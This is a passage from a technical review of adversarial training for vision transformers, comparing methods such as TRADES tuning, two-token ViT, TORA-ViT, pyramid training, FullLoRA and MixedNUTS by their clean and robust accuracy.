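Limited data is the best-supported explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wu and colleagues, an adversarially trained ViT-B/2 reached 77.16% clean accuracy with real images alone and 94.40% with 90% synthetic images. They didn't train an ordinary ViT-B/2 for comparison, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the loss with synthetic images is at most 5.6 points. The loss with real images alone was almost certainly larger, because otherwise ordinary training on those images would reach less than 83%, a poor result on CIFAR-10. ViT-L/2, trained for longer, reached 95.76%, so its loss is at most 4.2 points.

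Limited capacity is less convincing as the main cause, at least among networks of the usual sizes. XCiT-L12 has four times as many weights as XCiT-S12 but loses slightly more clean accuracy. The comparison is confounded because XCiT-L12 was trained against two attack steps instead of one, and a stronger attack may reduce clean accuracy more. XCiT-L12 also became more robust, so its extra capacity may have gone toward robustness. Similarly, moving from ViT-H to ViT-g in AdvXL raised only robust accuracy.

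None of these results rules out fragile features as part of the cause. If robust networks still lost several points of clean accuracy when trained on the same huge dataset as ordinary networks, that would be good evidence that fragile features contribute.

### A trade-off or a poor recipe?

All of these theories concern the best classifier possible with a given set of resources. Real training runs often fall short of it, and when they do, a network can gain both clean and robust accuracy. The two trade off only when no available change of settings improves one without harming the other.

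Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images for 2,000 epochs and varied only β, the TRADES weight that is supposed to trade clean accuracy for robustness.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21% | 71.22% | 4.79% | 23.99% |
| 3 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 5.65% | 23.04% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 71.06% | 5.93% | 23.01% |
| 5 | 93.39% | 70.98% | 6.61% | 22.41% |
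| 6 | 93.07% | 70.69% | 6.93% | 22.38% |

Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.28 points and robust accuracy by 0.62. The stronger penalty reduced boundary error by 0.66 points, but natural error rose by about twice as much. The lower clean accuracy at β = 6 therefore can't be attributed to greater robustness, because the network was also less robust.

The decline in robust accuracy is small for single runs on 10,000 test images, though it continues at every step from β = 3 to β = 6. The fall in clean accuracy is more certain. Wu and colleagues chose β = 3 for their main CIFAR-10 runs, but β = 2 looks like the better choice. Its clean accuracy is 0.86 points higher and its robust accuracy only 0.09 points lower, a difference of nine images. They tried nothing below 2, so a lower value might do as well.

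The best β depends on the set-up. For WideResNets trained on the same kind of synthetic data, earlier work found that β = 5 gave the most robust models. In the original TRADES experiments with ResNet-18, moving between β = 1 and β = 5 traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Label smoothing changed both accuracies slightly and in the same direction. At β = 5, raising it from 0 to 0.4 increased ViT-B/2's clean accuracy from 92.72% to 93.39% and its robust accuracy from 70.52% to 70.98%.

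Heavy augmentation did more harm to networks trained from random weights. On ImageNet-100, using all four methods together made XCiT-N12 less robust and lowered its clean accuracy from 66.78% to 56.64%. With light augmentation, the larger weight decay of 0.5 improved both robust and clean accuracy, raising the latter to 68.78%.

The table separates changes that improve clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness from those that trade robustness for it. Each row describes the change in the direction that raises clean accuracy, and all differences are in percentage points.

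| Network and dataset | Change | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-N12, ImageNet-100 | Heavy to light augmentation | +10.1 | +3.8 |
| XCiT-S12, ImageNet | Canonical to light recipe | +0.7 | +13.1 |
| ViT-B/2, CIFAR-10 | β from 6 to 3 | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| ViT-B/2, CIFAR-10 | β from 3 to 2 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | β from 5 to 1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| XCiT-S12, ImageNet | Adversarial to ordinary training | +8.0 | about −41.8 |

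The first three changes correct a poor recipe, and the fourth involves almost no trade-off. The last two trade clean accuracy against robustness, at least with the recipes tested. A better recipe could still reduce either trade-off, so a measured loss of clean accuracy is an upper estimate of the loss that robustness requires with the same data and network. This holds only against a fixed baseline, because ordinary training can improve too. Debenedetti and colleagues searched for a recipe that suits adversarial training but took their ordinary recipe from earlier work. Tuning both recipes equally, at several budgets, would show how much of the 8 points is a trade-off.

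## Can one model keep more of both kinds of accuracy?

Some researchers give a single transformer a few separate weights for clean and attacked images, and others combine an ordinary network with a robust one. Both approaches aim for a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training alone provides. But existing methods can already trade one for the other easily.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained ViT-B on ImageNet from random weights for 300 epochs, with and without attacks. The ordinary network reached 82.64% clean accuracy and had no robustness at 4/255. The robust one reached 76.88% clean accuracy and 54.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted, another strong attack. A system that sent a random quarter of images to the ordinary network and the rest to the robust one would have 78.3%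 clean accuracy and at least 40.6% robust accuracy, provided the attacker can't predict the choice or keep retrying.

A useful method should at least beat this coin toss. To improve on the existing trade-off, it should also beat the best robust network on either clean or robust accuracy without doing worse on the other.

### Two class tokens

The simplest way to train for both goals is to add the two losses,

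$$\alpha\,L\big(f(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

With all weights shared, ViT-B reached 82.37% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues then gave the network two class tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared everything else. The extra token adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million.

In this version of ViT-B, the final layer classifies from the average of the patch tokens, excluding the class token. The class token can therefore affect the output only through the patch tokens, which attend to it in each block. It switches the model between a clean mode and a robust mode.

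| ViT-B on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Two tokens, α = 0.5, clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Two tokens, α = 0.5, robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |
| Two tokens, α = 0.4, clean mode | 83.76% | not given |
| Two tokens, α = 0.4, robust mode | 78.25% | 52.19% |

The clean mode is 1.12 points more accurate than the ordinary network, so attacked images seem to act as useful augmentation. But the 83.76% and 52.19% figures come from different modes, and someone has to choose the mode before knowing whether an image has been attacked. A detector could make the choice, but a white-box attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

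The robust mode therefore has to be judged alone. Under AutoAttack and MultiTargeted it reached 49.55%, about nine points better than the coin toss at the same clean accuracy. Compared with pure adversarial training, it gained 1.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.6 points of robust accuracy, so it still trades one for the other, though on fairly good terms. Inference takes as much compute as a single ViT-B. Training takes about four passes per image instead of three, because the network learns from both versions of every image.

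Training needed more than one attack step. With either of two one-step attacks, the robust mode ended with 0% robust accuracy, and the clean mode's accuracy fell to about 81%, lower than with ordinary training. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that catastrophic overfitting was the cause. Using five steps instead of two added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy.

Using separate position vectors, patch embeddings or layer-normalisation scales and offsets worked about as well as using separate tokens. In ResNet-50, clean and attacked images could share their batch statistics, as long as each kind had its own scale and offset. Mixed statistics were therefore not the main obstacle to joint training that earlier work had supposed them to be. Rebuffi and colleagues have no theory of why so few separate weights make such a difference.

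### Averaging the tokens

Instead of choosing between the modes, a user can fix a token somewhere between them:

$$\phi=\beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

If one of the 768 numbers is 0.8 in the clean token and −0.4 in the adversarial token, then at β = 0.3 the combined value is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.04. The same calculation gives the other 767, and the network then runs as usual. Rebuffi and colleagues call the result an adversarial model soup, after an earlier method that averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

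They also tried two alternatives. One averages the output probabilities of the two modes, which takes two forward passes. The other averages all the weights of two separately trained networks, one ordinary and one robust. The table gives clean accuracy.

| β | Average of tokens | Average of probabilities | Average of separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25% | 78.25% | 76.88% |
| 0.2 | 79.14% | 81.26% | 1.38% |
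| 0.4 | 80.50% | 82.81% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 83.24% | 0.14% |
| 0.6 | 82.38% | 83.47% | 0.10% |
| 0.8 | 83.54% | 83.68% | 43.25% |
| 1 | 83.76% | 83.76% | 82.64% |

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks produces a network that doesn't work, because a given weight need not have the same function in both. With shared weights, increasing β smoothly raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy from 52.19%. Averaging probabilities gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than averaging tokens, but took twice as much compute at inference.

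A soup with a fixed β has no hidden or random part, so an attacker can compute ordinary gradients through it. AutoAttack should therefore test its robustness properly, but Rebuffi and colleagues seem to have used AutoAttack only on the purely adversarial network and the robust mode. They seem to have tested the soups in between with PGD.

### TORA-ViT

TORA-ViT, from Li and Xu's *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers* (2023), leaves a pre-trained ViT-B unchanged and adds an accuracy adapter, a robustness adapter and a gate after the MLP of every block. Each adapter is a small two-layer network with a residual connection and its own class token. The gate controls how much of each adapter's output is used.

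The gate works like attention, with queries from the original block and keys and values from the adapters. For each pair of tokens it computes a score s_A for the accuracy adapter and s_R for the robustness adapter. The softmax compares the two adapters instead of comparing tokens, so the accuracy adapter's weight is

$$g_A=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_R}},$$

and the robustness adapter gets 1 − g_A. With scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. The block adds the weighted values to its original output after a layer normalisation. At the end of the network, each class token has its own classifier, and TORA-ViT averages their predictions.

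Training takes nine epochs. For the first six, it alternates between training the accuracy adapter on clean images and the robustness adapter on attacked ones, updating the gate in both cases. For the last three, it freezes the adapters and trains the gate on a combined loss, with weight λ on attacked images and 1 − λ on clean ones. Training uses FGSM attacks, and the tests use FGSM and five-step PGD, all at 1/255.

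| λ | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.10% | 48.44% | 23.26% |
| 0.3 | 84.03% | 51.85% | 33.84% |
| 0.5 | 83.66% | 54.75% | 37.99% |
| 0.7 | 81.11% | 65.75% | 50.99% |
| 0.9 | 80.34% | 74.19% | 57.50% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases accuracy under PGD by more than ten points and barely reduces clean accuracy. Beyond 0.3, changing λ mostly improves one kind of accuracy while reducing the other.

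TORA-ViT's robust accuracies are much less impressive than they look, because its attack budget of 1/255 is a quarter of the usual one. Singh's ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem kept 66.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, twice that budget, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 75.9%. TORA-ViT has also probably adapted partly to the FGSM attacks it trained on, because at λ = 0.9 five small PGD steps lowered its accuracy by almost 17 points more than one large FGSM step did.

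Li and Xu don't report results under AutoAttack or under an attack aimed at the gate. The gate's scores depend on the image, so an attacker can try to shift weight towards the fragile accuracy adapter. PGD already does this to some extent, because its gradient passes through the gate. But the gate is a softmax, so it passes back very little gradient when it strongly favours one adapter, as attention does when a weight is near-certain. An attack with an extra loss term on the gate's scores might therefore find failures that PGD misses.

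Most of the benefit seems to come from having two adapters. At λ = 0.9, a single adapter reached 72.3% clean accuracy and 30.1% under PGD. AdapterFusion, an existing way to combine two adapters, reached 79.5% and 55.3%, and the new gate added only 0.8 and 2.2 points to those figures. Inference takes 26.0 billion operations per image, compared with 17.6 billion for the original network with a new final layer. Users should expect evidence of robustness at 4/255 under AutoAttack, because the method needs nearly 50% more computation.

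### Pyramid adversarial training

Some adversarial training aims to improve clean accuracy and accuracy on unfamiliar images, with no attacker in mind. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, say explicitly that they are not concerned with adversarial robustness. They train on clean and attacked images together, and their attack changes the image at several scales at once:

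$$x^{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\sum_{s} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon_s}(\delta_s)\Big).$$

At scale s, all pixels in an s-by-s square share one change per colour channel. The default scales are 32, 16 and 1, with multipliers m of 20, 10 and 1 applied to a limit ε_s of 6/255. On a 224-pixel image, the attack can shift each of 49 large squares by up to 120/255 per channel, each of 196 smaller squares by up to 60/255, and each pixel by up to a further 6/255. The coarse changes are large but resemble changes in lighting, so the object usually stays recognisable.

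The attack pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. When Herrmann and colleagues instead used an attack that raised the loss on the correct class, they saw strong label leaking.

Herrmann and colleagues' other main technique is matched dropout. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, and stochastic depth skips random layers. Adversarial training usually switches both off for attacked images, so these images update the whole network while clean images update only parts of it. This favours the attacked images, because testing also uses the whole network. Matched dropout instead uses the same random choices for a clean image, its attacked copy and the attack that produces it.

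The table shows results for ViT-B trained on ImageNet at 224 pixels. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers often misclassify, ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted images. The ImageNet-C score measures error, so lower is better.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.92% | 17.48% | 38.24% | 52.46 |
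| Random pyramid changes | 80.06% | 19.15% | 39.78% | 52.49 |
| Pixel attack at 4/255, matched dropout | 80.42% | 19.15% | 45.39% | 47.68 |
| Pyramid attack, matched dropout | 81.71% | 22.99% | 47.66% | 44.99 |
| Pyramid attack, no dropout on attacked images | 79.43% | 14.13% | 52.34% | 54.70 |

Pyramid training with matched dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Random changes of the same form barely helped, so most of the gain depends on the attack. Without matched dropout, clean accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

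None of these results is evidence of worst-case robustness. Rebuffi's ViT-B with fully shared weights was also trained on both clean and attacked images, and it had 0% robust accuracy at 4/255. The pyramid network also shares all its weights, so it could easily be just as fragile, although it was trained with a different attack. The method increases training compute but not inference compute.

The pyramid shape may also matter less than these results suggest. Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks with two class tokens and averaged their accuracy over eight versions of ImageNet. Training with standard ℓ∞ attacks gave 60.56% and training with pyramid attacks gave 60.49%, compared with 55.84% for ordinary training.

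### Adversarial fine-tuning with few weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network without changing its original weights. For a frozen matrix W of size d × k, it learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and uses W + BA. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank r = 32, LoRA trains 49,152 new weights instead of 589,824, or about 8% as many. A user can store one ordinary network and a small add-on for robustness.

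Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, found that adversarial and ordinary training produce very different scales and offsets in layer normalisation. They therefore put a new layer normalisation in front of each low-rank module, so that the layer computes

$$h=Wx+BA\,\mathrm{LN}(x),$$

and they add such modules to the patch embedding and the final classifier as well as to attention and the MLPs. They fine-tuned ViT-B for 40 epochs with ten-step PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

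| Dataset | All weights | LoRA | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.83 / 48.26 | 84.11 / 45.13 | 87.16 / 46.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.02 / 27.49 | 63.91 / 22.53 | 61.23 / 25.80 |
| Imagenette | 93.40 / 67.60 | 94.00 / 60.00 | 93.48 / 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet | 44.79 / 22.07 | 45.12 / 18.42 | 45.25 / 20.80 |
| ImageNet | 73.82 / 47.39 | 73.84 / 42.32 | 73.98 / 45.17 |

The low-rank restriction doesn't reliably improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 result, FullLoRA gained 4.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.3 points of robust accuracy, whereas choosing randomly between the ordinary and the fully fine-tuned network would lose about 13 points of robust accuracy for the same gain. But on the other four datasets, FullLoRA did worse than random choice, gaining less than half a point of clean accuracy and losing between 1.3 and 3.6 points of robust accuracy.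 On CIFAR-10 with the smaller ViT-S, it lost about a point of each.

The ImageNet row is useful only for comparing the three methods with each other. Yuan and colleagues report a budget of 8/255, but 47% is far above the 33% that Singh's much more heavily trained ConvNeXt-B reached at that budget, so the tests may have used a smaller budget.

FullLoRA trains about 5% as many weights as full fine-tuning but takes 75% as long, because the attacks still use the whole network. It also needs a different learning rate. Yuan and colleagues used SGD with a rate of 5 for both low-rank methods and 0.1 for full fine-tuning. Plain LoRA adds no computation at inference, since BA can be added to W after training. FullLoRA's extra layer normalisation prevents this merging, although Yuan and colleagues call the added computation negligible. The finished network is deterministic, so AutoAttack is an appropriate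 test.

Newer work applies the idea to CLIP, whose image encoder is often a vision transformer. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines LoRA with the min-max objective when there are only a few labelled images per class, and reports large gains under FGSM and PGD attacks. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) replaces fixed-strength attacks with a curriculum that varies attack strength during training, much as ε-warm-up does.

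*Elytra* (2025) uses a rank-16 LoRA as a security patch for a ViT or Swin that is already in use. A small patch is easier to ship than a replacement network, but an attacker who obtains the patch can compute gradients through the patched network, so a patch trained only on old attacks may not stop new ones.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

The last approach needs no new training of either network. It runs both on every image and averages their probabilities:

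$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}.$$

An attacker can make the ordinary network put all its probability on a wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class. The robust network can outweigh this only if its margin m, the gap between its two highest probabilities, satisfies

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

No margin can exceed 1, so α must be at least 0.5. At α = 0.6, the robust network needs a margin of 0.67. Here are three made-up cases for a picture of a dog:

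| Image | Ordinary network | Robust network | Mixture at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | dog 1.00 | wolf 0.40, dog 0.30 | dog 0.58, wolf 0.24 |
| Attacked | wolf 1.00 | dog 0.85, wolf 0.05 | dog 0.51, wolf 0.43 |
| Attacked | wolf 1.00 | dog 0.60, wolf 0.20 | wolf 0.52, dog 0.36 |

The mixture works well if the robust network is unsure when it is wrong on clean images and confident when it is right under attack. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024; not the group that compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50) found this pattern in many published robust models, including ones from Debenedetti's and Singh's groups. In the third case, however, the mixture is wrong even though the robust network is right. This could happen often, since robust networks are usually not very confident even when they are right.

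MixedNUTS therefore stretches the robust network's class scores h before mixing:

$$h'=s\cdot|u|^{p}\cdot\mathrm{sign}(u),\qquad u=\mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h)+c\big).$$

The power p widens large gaps and narrows small ones. With p = 3, u values of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, while 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.125 and 0.027. The robust network's ranking of the classes rarely changes, but its confident answers count for more. MixedNUTS also converts the ordinary network's output to probability 1 for its top class, so higher confidence under attack can't increase that network's influence.

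Only s, p, c and α need to be set. A program attacks the robust network once on a small set of images, then tries 512 combinations of these values. It keeps the combination that leaves the fewest confident mistakes on clean images while preserving a chosen share of the robust answers. For ImageNet, attacking 1,000 images took just under three hours on one GPU, and the search took seconds.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust model and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. That model was presumably the WideResNet-70-16 with 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy. If so, choosing at random between it and an ordinary network, even one with perfect clean accuracy, would lose at least 13 points of robust accuracy for the same clean gain. MixedNUTS doesn't quite escape the trade-off, but it comes closer under strong attacks than any other method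 covered here.

Earlier mixtures were less efficient but also beat the coin toss. In 2023, *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* reported halving the robust model's clean error while keeping 80% of its robust accuracy, mostly in tests with ResNets. A coin toss that kept 80% of the robust accuracy could remove at most a fifth of the clean error. The paper also found that averaging probabilities works better than averaging raw class scores, probably because an attacker can push a raw score much further than a probability. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) also mixes probabilities but needs extra training, which MixedNUTS avoids.

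An attacker who knows about the mixture can also try to shrink the robust network's margin without changing its answer. The bare vote has no useful gradient, so AutoAttack alone could overstate robustness. Bai, Zhou and colleagues designed stronger attacks that get around the missing gradient, and chose their settings with a version of AutoAttack that records the smallest margin it finds. If the robust network's margin stays above the limit for every permitted change, the mixture can't fail, whatever the ordinary network outputs. But attacks can only estimate the smallest margin, and a better attack might find a smaller one.

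The main drawback is that both networks have to process every image. Two networks of equal size double the computation and the storage. Rebuffi's two-token ViT-B would avoid the extra storage, since its two modes share nearly all their weights. Averaging the two modes' probabilities, with a weight of 0.2 on the clean mode, raised clean accuracy from 78.25% to 81.26%. By the formula above, the robust mode would then need a margin of only 0.25 to withstand any attack on the clean mode.
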